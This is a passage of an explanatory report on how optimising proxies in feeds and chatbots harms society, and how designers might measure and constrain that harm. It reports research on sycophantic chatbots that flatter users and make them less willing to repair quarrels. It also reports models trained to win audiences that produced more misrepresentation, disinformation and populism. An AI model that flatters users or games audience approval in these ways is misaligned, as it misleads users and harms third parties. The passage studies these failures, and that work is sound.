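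Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same curve in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They paired true rewards with proxies of varying similarity and increased optimisation step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so over-optimisation was common but far from universal. That share depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers sampled.

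They explain the fall with geometry. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction in which its score rises. If the directions for the proxy and the true objective are less than 90° apart, a system that starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction raises both scores at first. When it reaches a side, it has to slide along it, which may lower the true objective while the proxy keeps rising. Each further side it meets is another chance for the true objective to start falling, so more optimisation makes a fall more likely.

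The same geometry shows when to stop. Suppose designers know that the true objective points within 30° of the proxy. As long as the system is moving within 60° of the proxy's direction, the true objective must be rising. Once the system turns further than that, the true objective may fall. Karwowski and colleagues use this to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall.

The rule also works for the four-attribute feed, which has a curved limit instead of flat sides. The angle between A + B and U is 45°. On the path in the earlier table, the feed's movement turns more than 45° away from A + B just as all four attributes reach 5, so the rule stops it exactly at the peak. Designers who thought the angle might be as large as 60° would stop before the peak, but U would already be above 19.

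But they do have to know something about the angle, which is again partial knowledge of the true objective. In the 80.7% of experiments without a fall, stopping early could not have helped and might have given up real gains. A company can also stop only its own software, so creators who have learned what a feed rewards will go on adapting to it.

Neth proposes a looser version that he calls "chill optimization". Designers build the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop when things seem to be getting worse. Then they try to build a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether the true objective is going up or down, without measuring every attribute or knowing any angles. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the process may never reach the best state and the first proxy may do harm from the start.

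OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is roughly how repeated patching looks when it goes well. Neth sees two difficulties in other cases. The effects of a proxy may be delayed, so designers keep optimising after the damage has begun. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, or because of other people's hostile actions, and designers might then abandon a proxy that was helping.

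### Four conditions to test

These methods and the record of earlier patches suggest four conditions under which repeated patching is likely to keep working. Designers can check each condition before relying on the next patch.

1. Feedback arrives quickly. Designers can compare the time a harm takes to show up reliably with the time between their own changes to the system. If the harm takes six months to appear and the ranking changes every week, about 26 changes will have happened before anyone sees what the first one did.
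2. Designers can measure the side effects. They can deliberately introduce a mild version of the harm in a small trial and see whether their measurements detect it. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update would have failed this check for flattery.
3. The optimisation pressure is limited. In a trial, designers can train the system for longer than they plan to and check it against a measure that played no part in the training. A fall would show that the patched proxy is safe only up to a certain point, as with the repaired insulin reward.
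4. The damage is reversible. Designers can restore the previous version for a random group of users and see whether the harm goes away. The four-attribute model takes this for granted, since resources that the system moves back to well-being restore it in full.

Clickbait meets these conditions fairly well. Users react to it within months, their activity is easy to record, and a disappointing article does most of them no lasting harm.

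Social fragmentation fails the first condition because it may build up over years, while platforms typically test a feature for one or two weeks. It largely fails the second because a trial on individual users misses changes in what publishers and parties write. Elections and economic crises also affect trust between groups, which makes it hard to tell whether a metric caused a decline.

Reversibility is less certain. A company can restore an old ranking formula in a day, but publishers may keep the habits they learned under the new one, and people who have lost trust in each other may not regain it when their feeds change. Limited pressure is the only condition a company can meet by its own decision, for example by capping how far a new ranking may depart from the old one, but it would have to choose the cap without knowing where the harm begins.

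## Why can society be harmed while every individual measure improves?

Social media posts and chatbot responses also affect people who never see them. A company that records only its users' reactions will miss these effects, so it may find that a change benefits every user it tests even though the change leaves them all worse off. Economists call such effects on other people externalities. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the term to AI systems' effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Some externalities are good, as when a research tool leads to discoveries that help people who never paid for it.

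### An example with a local news story

Suppose that everyone in a town opens the same app each morning, and the top item is a report on the council's plan to close a school. Reading it is worth 1.0 to each user. The company then develops software that picks a tailored item for each person, worth 1.2. But if few people know about the school plan, the town can't discuss it or object to it, and everyone suffers whatever they read themselves. So each user also loses something as other people leave the shared item:

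value to a user = value of the user's own item − 0.5 × share of others who have left the shared item

The company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. The table shows what it would find at different stages.

| Users with tailored items | Value to a user with the shared item | Value to a user with a tailored item | Gap in the A/B test | Average over all users |
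|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 1.195 | 0.2 | 0.997 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.505 | 0.705 | 0.2 | 0.703 |

The first test shows a gain of 0.2, so the company launches the software. It keeps 1% of users on the shared item to check its decision, and this comparison also shows a gain of 0.2. Yet once everyone has a tailored item, each user is at 0.7, down from 1.0 at the start.

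Each person who switches gains 0.2, but the others lose 0.5 in total. In a town of 50,000, each neighbour loses 0.00001, which is far too little to notice. Nobody has a reason to switch back alone, because that person would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

With a smaller externality, the same launch would be a good idea. If users lost only 0.1 times the share of others who had left, each would end up at 1.1 under universal tailoring. The A/B test would again show a gain of 0.2, so the company cannot tell from the test which situation it is in.

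The company could also survey people, but it might still not connect the fall to tailoring. If it asks people to rate the item they read, the average rating rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and stays there, so the ratings don't capture the loss. If it asks how satisfied they are overall, the average does fall, but plenty of other things may have changed in the town over the same months, and the company's own randomised test seems to show that tailoring helps.

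### Randomising whole communities

The A/B test misses the harm because both groups live in the same town and lose the same amount from their neighbours' tailored feeds. This loss cancels out when the company subtracts one group's average from the other's. Facebook's comparison groups had a similar weakness, since users on the old feed still saw posts from parties that had adapted to the new feed.

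The company could instead randomise whole towns. If 50 towns get tailored items for everyone and 50 keep the shared item, the averages are 0.7 and 1.0, which shows the loss of 0.3. The company could also vary the share of users who get tailored items. Users who still had the shared item would be at 0.95 in towns where 10% of people had switched to tailored items and at 0.55 where 90% had. They all read the same report, so the difference must come from what their neighbours see.

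This works only as far as the harm stays inside each town. Suppose that a fraction w of the loss depends on a user's own town and the rest depends on the country as a whole. With half the towns on tailored items, the experiment would find:

measured effect = 0.2 − 0.5 × w

If w is 1, the measured effect is the true one, −0.3. If w is 0.6, the measured effect is only −0.1, and if w is below 0.4, tailoring wrongly appears to help. Hostility between national parties doesn't stay mostly local, though a dispute about a local school probably does. The company could randomise countries instead, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways. Even with towns, the experiment has only 100 units to compare, however many users live in them, so it could easily miss a small effect. It also has to run for as long as the harm takes to build up.

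### Individual values and societal values

The people in this example care only about their own benefit, and the company's mistake is in how it tests. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues trace part of the problem to an earlier step, when platforms choose what to value. In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, they argue that feeds already embody values, and that these centre on the individual user's sense of control, enjoyment and stimulation.

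Platforms have long measured more than engagement. But a survey about a post records one user's experience, and moderators mostly deal with single posts bad enough to break a rule. When engineers change a feed, they judge the change mainly by how many people open the app each day or month, and how often. Some platforms also have secondary metrics for broader effects, but they can put usage first. Facebook once tried demoting posts that its users considered "bad for the world", and cancelled the change because people used Facebook less.

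Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, suggests that we shouldn't be surprised when software that doesn't represent society harms it. The warning is fair, but such software won't necessarily do harm, because what people enjoy may also be good for those around them. Bernstein and colleagues cite the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who argued that marginalised groups lack equal access to public debate and need forums of their own. Ranking by engagement can help people find such forums, but it can also help their harassers gain an audience. Bernstein and colleagues leave open whether serving individuals is good or bad for society overall.

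Korinek and Balwit draw a related distinction between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about. If he doesn't mind and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

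The feed does the same damage whether Mark is dismayed by it or indifferent to it, but the remedies differ. If he is dismayed, he needs a better objective and will probably welcome one. If he is indifferent, he already has the objective he wants, so somebody else has to change his incentives or restrict what he may do. Much of the earlier discussion of patching assumes that he is dismayed.

Korinek and Balwit think a system can be acceptable even if it has some externalities. A system that displaces some jobs may create enough value to be worth having, and social alignment requires only that its operator weigh harms to other people as society would. This assumes that society has a view, and they acknowledge that it has no settled view on many questions.

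*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern to the whole economy. It argues that markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and spending. If AI systems replace that work, each company may gain by handing more decisions to AI, since rivals that keep close human oversight fall behind. Output could grow quickly while people lose influence over what the economy produces. Direct alignment of every AI system would not prevent this, because each system would be doing what its operator wanted. This possible future depends on AI replacing human labour very broadly and on governments failing to respond in time.

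### Flattering chatbots and the other side of a quarrel

When a chatbot takes its user's side in a quarrel, it may also harm the person the user quarrelled with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. In the third, each participant recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

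Participants then rated how much they had been in the right, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how participants who got the flattering replies differed from those who got the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

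| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (−28%) | −1.03 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. Those who discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot also reported being 13% more likely to use it again. A company that compared the two chatbots on these measures would choose the flattering one.

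Making replies less warm or labelling them as AI-written seems unlikely to help. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone affected participants' judgement of the dispute as much as warm ones did. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery in ordinary use. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The 10% difference could therefore come from flattery making people less willing to apologise, from criticism making them more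 willing, or from both. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also recorded only what people intended to do after a single exchange, not what they later did.

They are still good evidence that users' ratings can rise while their willingness to make peace falls. This harm, unlike the loss in the town example, showed up in an experiment that randomised individuals, because it appears in the user's own answers. A company could run the same test if it asked users about the quarrel as well as the chatbot.

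Slower effects would be harder to detect. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. If that happened widely, even people who never use a chatbot would face more unresolved quarrels. Researchers could not detect this by comparing users after one conversation.

### Models trained to win customers, voters and followers

Companies, candidates and influencers also compete, and a message that helps one of them win may harm everyone else. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

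For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the winning message and, in one version of the training, to predict the audience's comments as well. They then tested it on 1,024 new sources per task and had GPT-4o check each message against its source. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

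The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Task and flaw | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
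| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates went up. The trained models also won slightly more than half of their contests against their untrained versions. Qwen won 57.5% of the social media contests but only 50.5% of the sales contests, while Llama won 55.9% in sales.

Training changed one candidate's statement from describing a "defender of our Constitution" to attacking "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou accept that populism can express what people really feel, but they count it as a harm here because it came from training the models to win, and because it divides people into "us" and "them".

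The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, but this was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The results also depended on the simulated audience. When the researchers described its members by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence is therefore fairly good for populism and misrepresentation and weak for the other flaws.

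Real people responded much like the simulated customers. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 520 times, or 56.2%. El and Zou did not repeat this check for elections or social media, where real readers might know enough to reject an invented claim.

A seller who trains a model this way takes customers from a rival who doesn't. If both do it, neither has an advantage, but customers of both read more false claims. El and Zou describe this as a race to the bottom. They infer the race from their result, since they trained each model once and did not simulate rivals who keep retraining against each other. They also tried to train a model through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election material. They report no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

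### How to measure social fragmentation

Social fragmentation has four parts that researchers can measure: how much news people have in common, how much they dislike the other political side, how much they trust one another, and how often they have contact with people from other groups.

For shared news, *RADio* and related work use a metric called Fragmentation. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) introduced it, and Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, proposed a way of calculating such metrics that takes account of an item's position in the list. In outline, the calculation goes as follows:

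1. Software groups articles about the same event into one story.
2. Each story that the system recommends to a user gets a weight of 1 ÷ its position in the list, because people read the top items most. The weights are then scaled to add up to 100%.
3. The software compares two users' weights on a scale from 0, for identical recommendations, to 1, for nothing in common.
4. It averages the result over all pairs of users.

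Suppose one user's list is the school closure, the election and football, in that order, while another's is football, the school closure and the weather. The three positions have weights of 55%, 27% and 18%. The distance in the third step is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two users' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint between them. It is 0.57 here because the users share two of their three stories, but in different positions. In the town example, Fragmentation would rise from 0 to 1 if the shared item were replaced by tailored items that were each about a different story.

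No single user has a Fragmentation score, because the calculation needs at least two people. The score also treats two users as having the same news even if they read opposite accounts of the same event. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) addresses another weakness, which is that the score depends on how well the software groups articles into stories. The metric covers only what a system recommends, not what people hear from friends or on television. A low score is also not always the goal. Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect a high score under a liberal model of democracy, which emphasises personal development and autonomy, and a low one under models that emphasise common debate.

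The other three parts have their own gaps.

| Part | Common way to measure it | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | Ratings of each party from 0 to 100 degrees | What people know about the other side, and whether they ever meet |
| Trust | Survey questions such as whether most people can be trusted | Which people the respondent has in mind, and whether they deserve trust |
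| Cross-group contact | Counts of friendships, conversations or replies between groups | Whether the contact is friendly, and contact that nobody records |

Even one set of ratings can mislead. Researchers often subtract a person's rating of the opposing party from their rating of their own party. Someone who rates their own party at 80 degrees and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. If they become disillusioned with their own party and lower their rating of it to 60, the gap falls to 40, although they dislike the other party as much as before.

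The four parts can also move in different directions. If a feed showed a whole country the same infuriating story every morning, Fragmentation would be zero but dislike would probably rise. Angry replies between opponents count as contact but are unlikely to build trust. A feed with no politics might reduce hostility while leaving people with less news in common.

*D-RDW* (2025), a comparison of news recommenders, gives some evidence that even measures of news coverage can rank systems differently. Of the three systems with the lowest Fragmentation, only one was also among the highest scorers on Representation, which measures how recommendations differ in their coverage of political parties.

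The Twitter audit described earlier found a clearer split between measures. Ranking the feed by users' stated preferences improved a measure of hostile content, worsened a measure of contact, and made no clear difference to affective polarisation.

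## How can a harm to society be written into an objective or a constraint?

Designers can subtract predicted harm from each item's score, limit total harm, reward items that opposing groups both approve of, or stop the system from changing anything its objective leaves out. These methods need different data and have different weaknesses.

### A weighted penalty

The simplest construction gives each item this score:

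score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted harm

Here λ is the amount of engagement the designers will give up to avoid one unit of harm. It works like a pollution tax, which charges a factory for the damage it does to its neighbours. In the earlier town example, a tailored item was worth 1.2 to its reader but caused the rest of the town a loss of 0.5. Subtracting that loss lowers the item's score to 0.7, below the shared report's 1.0, so the software keeps the report. This works only if somebody has first estimated the loss, for instance through an experiment that randomises whole towns.

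In practice λ is a judgement, and it decides what people see. Suppose three items compete for the top of a feed, with these invented figures:

| Item | Engagement | Harm | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Report on a party's tax plan | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Recipe | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The insult comes first if λ is below 0.5, the report if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the recipe above that.

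The software must predict how harmful each candidate item would be before anyone sees it. That is feasible for hostility, because a single post can be more or less hostile. It is much harder for the Fragmentation metric, which compares what different users see, because the same report can raise Fragmentation if only one reader gets it and lower it if everybody does.

The weakness of a weighted penalty is that enough extra engagement can always outweigh the harm. With λ at 1, the report ranks first. If writers then learn to make insults more gripping and the insult's engagement rises to 13, its score becomes 7 and it returns to the top. The harm from the top post rises from 2 to 6, although λ hasn't changed. Facebook had this problem when it halved the scores of bad posts, because some scored so high that they still ranked at the top.

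### A limit on harm

A constraint fixes the amount of harm and lets λ adjust:

maximise average engagement, provided that average harm ≤ limit

The software can go on ranking by the penalised score. After each period it updates λ by a simple rule, and never lets it fall below zero:

new λ = old λ + step × (measured harm − limit)

The penalty increases when harm exceeds the limit and decreases when harm is below it. The table shows this rule applied to the same three items, with a limit of 3 and a step of 0.12.

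| Week | λ | Top item | Measured harm | λ for next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Insult | 6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | Insult | 6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.72 | Report | 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Report | 2 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.48 | Insult | 6 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.84 | Report | 2 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.72 | Report | 2 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.60 | Report | 2 | 0.48 |

Weeks 5 to 8 then repeat indefinitely. Harm averages exactly 3 and engagement averages 8.5, the most any mix of these items can achieve within the limit. The feed still leads with an insult one week in four, because the system uses all the harm the limit allows. But if writers raise the insult's engagement to 13, λ climbs to around 1.25 and average harm stays at 3.

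With a constraint, the ranking still requires a harm prediction for each item, and the update requires a regular measurement of the harm that actually occurred. If the designers add up the predictions instead of measuring the harm, they will limit only predicted harm and won't notice when the predictions are wrong. A separate measurement, such as a survey of how warmly people feel towards the other party, would catch some of those errors.

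Late measurements are the main weakness. If the harm figures in the example arrived four weeks late, λ would keep rising for four weeks after the insults had gone, reaching 2.16, and the feed would lead with recipes for five weeks. Fragmentation may take years to show up. A measurement can also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. For example, a bitter election would raise λ even if the ranking had not contributed to the bitterness.

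### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking rewards bridging, which *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Bridging may reduce harm to society, so the objective does not have to define that harm. Ovadya and Thorburn expect conflict to continue in a more productive form, and they do not want everyone to hold the same beliefs. In the simplest version, an item ranks highly if groups that usually disagree both approve of it.

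The formula has to prevent one group's enthusiasm from making up for another's dislike. Take two posts with the following approval rates:

| Post | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average ranks the partisan post first, while the minimum ranks the moderate one first. The average also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If group 1 made up 90% of users, the partisan post's average would be 0.875, but its minimum would still be 0.20. However, the minimum ignores any gain that doesn't raise the lower of the two rates. If group 1's approval of the moderate post rose to 0.95, the post's minimum would not change. Multiplying the two rates is a compromise. It scores the partisan post 0.19, the moderate post 0.25 and the improved moderate post 0.475.

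All these formulas need to know who belongs to which group, and few platforms ask. X's Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch, infers people's viewpoints from their votes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Community Notes by X*, a walk-through of the algorithm, explains that "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. These ratings form a huge grid of raters and notes, which is mostly empty because each person rates only a small fraction of the notes. The software fills in the pattern with a method called matrix factorisation, which models each rating as a sum of four terms:

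predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The second, i_u, is high for raters who are generous to every note. The third, i_n, is high for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. In the last term, f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single axis of opinion. Their product is positive if they have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. The software picks the values that best reproduce the known ratings. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), an analysis of how X's model divides raters into camps, the decision to publish a note depends on i_n.

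To see why this helps, suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the axis and 10 are at −1, μ is 0.5, and nobody is unusually generous or strict.

| Note | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Plain average | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bridging | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two notes have almost the same average rating, but the model attributes the partisan note's support to shared viewpoint and gives it no credit for helpfulness. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), which proposes using the method against misinformation, notes that the platform doesn't have to define "liberal" or "conservative", because the axis is whatever best explains differences in voting. Polis, a public consultation tool that Taiwan has used, sorts people into clusters and promotes comments with support across them. The original paper, *Birdwatch* (2022), prefers a continuous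 axis because it doesn't require people to fall into distinct groups.

When the two sides sit at +1 and −1, however, the helpfulness term i_n is the equally weighted average of their two ratings minus μ, not the minimum of the two. The partisan post from the earlier table would get 0.075 and the moderate one 0, though a bridging system should rank the moderate one higher. The publication threshold forces agreement instead. If a note needs an i_n of 0.4, the two sides' ratings must average 0.9, and since nobody can rate above 1, neither side's rating can be below 0.8. The model is therefore better suited to deciding whether to publish a note than to ranking middling posts in a feed.

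The result also depends on where the software puts zero on the axis. If zero were at the average rater, the 90 would be at +0.2 and the 10 at −1.8, and the partisan note would get an i_n of 0.4 and pass. Designers can discourage this by making the fitting procedure penalise large values of i_n, so that the procedure attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

A deeper weakness is that approval across groups does not guarantee a benefit to society. Both sides may approve of a pleasant falsehood, or one side may reject an accurate note that embarrasses it. Ovadya and Thorburn also leave open how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking a whole feed this way. So far, platforms have adopted the method mainly to check posts. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which uses people's ratings as one indication of whether their views differ.

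### Holding unmentioned attributes fixed

Another approach is to keep the flawed proxy and forbid the system to touch anything the proxy leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute feed, the proxy A + B leaves out diversity (C) and community well-being (D), which the true objective U also counts. The constraint is:

maximise A + B, provided that C and D keep their starting values

Suppose C and D both start at 6. Their squares use 72 of the 100 units of resources, which leaves 28 for A and B. The system does best by splitting these equally, so A and B each reach √14, or 3.74. U is then 12 + 7.48 = 19.48. Without the constraint, the system would have driven C and D to zero, and U would have been 14.14.

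Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 explains why this works. If C and D are fixed, U equals the proxy plus a constant, here A + B + 12. Any gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in U, and over-optimisation cannot occur. In general, changes in the attributes the proxy includes must affect it exactly as they affect U when the other attributes stay at their starting levels.

The system stops slightly short of the maximum U of 20 because reaching it would reduce diversity and well-being. The shortfall can be larger if the feed starts in a poor state. If C and D start at 1, the constraint keeps them at 1, and U can't rise above 16. Holding attributes fixed prevents further loss without restoring what a community has already lost.

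Neth's objection to updating the proxy applies here too, because a system cannot hold community well-being steady if nobody can measure whether it has changed. The full list of unmentioned attributes is also long, and probably includes some that nobody has thought of.

Researchers have tried to avoid the need for a list of attributes by penalising change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise the difference between the likely state of the world and its likely state if the AI had never existed. Such a penalty blocks good changes along with bad ones, and somebody has to decide how much change to allow. Suppose the feed starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6, and designers can somehow cap the total distance it moves. A cap of 5 would let it reach a U of 19.97, which is almost perfect, but with a cap of 10 it would end at 16, no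 better than where it began. The designers could not tell from the proxy which of these results their cap would produce.

### From a survey scale to a reordered feed

Penalties and limits both require a number for the harm. Social scientists have spent decades writing survey questions and coding rules to measure concepts such as distrust. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024) turned one of these scales into a ranking rule and coined the term "societal objective function" for it.

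They chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists had recently used in a study of 32,059 Americans. It covers eight variables:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting a lost election
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
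- reluctance to have contact with the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

People use the scale to rate their own attitudes, but a feed has to rank posts. Two of the researchers therefore rewrote each variable as a judgement about how far a post would promote that attitude in its readers. A rating of 1 means no sign of it, 2 means some sign and 3 means a strong presence. For dislike of the other party, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets 1, a post with one gets 2, and a post with both gets 3. The eight ratings add up to a score from 8 to 24.

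The two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023. Krippendorff's alpha for their total scores was 0.895, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. They then gave the same rubric to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that software could score any number of posts.

The main feed, called downranking, sorted posts from the lowest score to the highest and ignored engagement, so it corresponds to a penalty with an extremely large λ. Another feed kept the engagement order but replaced the worst posts with pro-democratic ones, which is a form of ban. A third hid the worst posts behind warnings. Jia and colleagues did not test intermediate values of λ, so their results don't show how much harm a feed could avoid for a modest loss of engagement.

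**Study 1** used the human ratings. In March 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 1,380 supporters of the two main US parties to seven groups. People in six groups spent about seven minutes on average reading a mock feed of 60 posts, and the seventh group saw no feed. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares each group's dislike of the other party with that of the group that saw the engagement-based feed, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

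| Feed | Difference in dislike (degrees) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Downranking | −4.97 | −0.25 |
| Remove and replace | −4.48 | −0.20 |
| Content warnings | −3.21 (not significant) | −0.18 |
| Date order | −4.82 | −0.23 |
| Balanced between the parties | −0.95 (not significant) | −0.06 |
| No feed | −8.07 | −0.40 |

Downranking reduced dislike by about five degrees, and people spent no less time on the feed. Republicans were as satisfied with it as with the engagement feed, and Democrats were more satisfied. Content warnings did worse, partly because people saw them as a much greater threat to free speech than the other feeds.

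The date-order feed reduced dislike just as much as the harm score did, without any scale, rubric or model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that engagement ranking may be the greatest risk. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ranking political posts by engagement, but it gives no evidence that the harm score reduces dislike more than dropping engagement ranking does. Jia and colleagues argue for the score because platforms want to curate feeds, which date order doesn't let them do.

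Support for undemocratic practices did not change under any feed. The reduction in dislike was clearest among people with weak party loyalties, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. With 21 comparisons among seven groups, some differences of this size could also be due to chance, so repeating the result was important.

In Study 2, the researchers checked GPT-4 against the human ratings on 200 posts that they had not used to develop the instructions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, and agreement on the total score was 0.78. Agreement on individual variables ranged from 0.81 for dislike of the other party to −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices, which is no better than chance. The researchers had rated 99% of the test posts as showing no support for such practices, so GPT-4's errors there barely affected the total. The validation is therefore weak evidence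 of how GPT-4 would rate the rare posts that attack democracy most directly.

In **Study 3**, run in June 2023, another 558 party supporters saw the engagement feed, the feed sorted by human ratings, or a feed sorted by GPT-4's scores. Average dislike was 74.8 degrees with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the human ratings (effect size −0.27) and 69.3 with GPT-4 (−0.25). Repeating the earlier result makes luck a less likely explanation, and the study shows that GPT-4 can replace the human raters for this purpose.

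All the effects are immediate reactions to a feed of only political posts. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics accounts for about 2% of Facebook posts and 6% of tweets, so the effect in an ordinary feed could be much smaller. Only large field trials can show whether the effect lasts. The studies also held the posts fixed, so they couldn't detect any change in what people write.

The rubric depends heavily on tone. In the instructions to GPT-4, "emotion or exaggeration" counts towards all eight variables and name-calling towards six. An angry post that protests a wrongful arrest without insulting anyone would get a 2 on six variables and, if it got a 1 on the other two, a total of 14. A polite post in favour of closing polling stations in the other party's areas could easily score lower. The instructions reserve a 3 for posts that support undemocratic practices with both name-calling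 and emotion, and they have no rule for posts that support them with neither. Even if GPT-4 gave the polite post a 3 for undemocratic practices, its total might be only 11, and the feed would show it above the angry post. Jia and colleagues recognise that anger can be a proper response to injustice, and they recommend balancing several values instead of relying on one.

### A social goal stated in a prompt

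Newer language models let designers skip the rubric, describe the goal in a few sentences and ask a model to rank the items. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,848 YouTube sessions based on the viewing histories of 97 Americans. For each session, a model received summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of 30 videos that YouTube had recommended next.

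One prompt asked the model to rank the 30 videos by how well they fitted the person's history. The other added a social goal. It asked for a range of legitimate political viewpoints, particularly among similarly relevant videos, and told the model to put conspiratorial or extremist content towards the end.

The researchers tried three models: GPT-4o-mini, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights are public. They focused on right-leaning sessions because they had few left-leaning ones. The first row of the table gives the chance that a problematic video ranks above an unproblematic one, so 0.50 means no preference. The next two rows give the same measure for videos that share the person's political leaning and for videos on the person's main topics. The last row shows how varied the political views are among the top ten videos, with higher figures meaning more variety. Cells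 with three figures give the results for GPT-4o-mini, Sol and Qwen3.8, in that order.

| | YouTube's order | History only | With the social goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic content | 0.48 | 0.61, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.43, 0.24, 0.29 |
| Same political leaning | 0.50 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Same topic | 0.51 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 |
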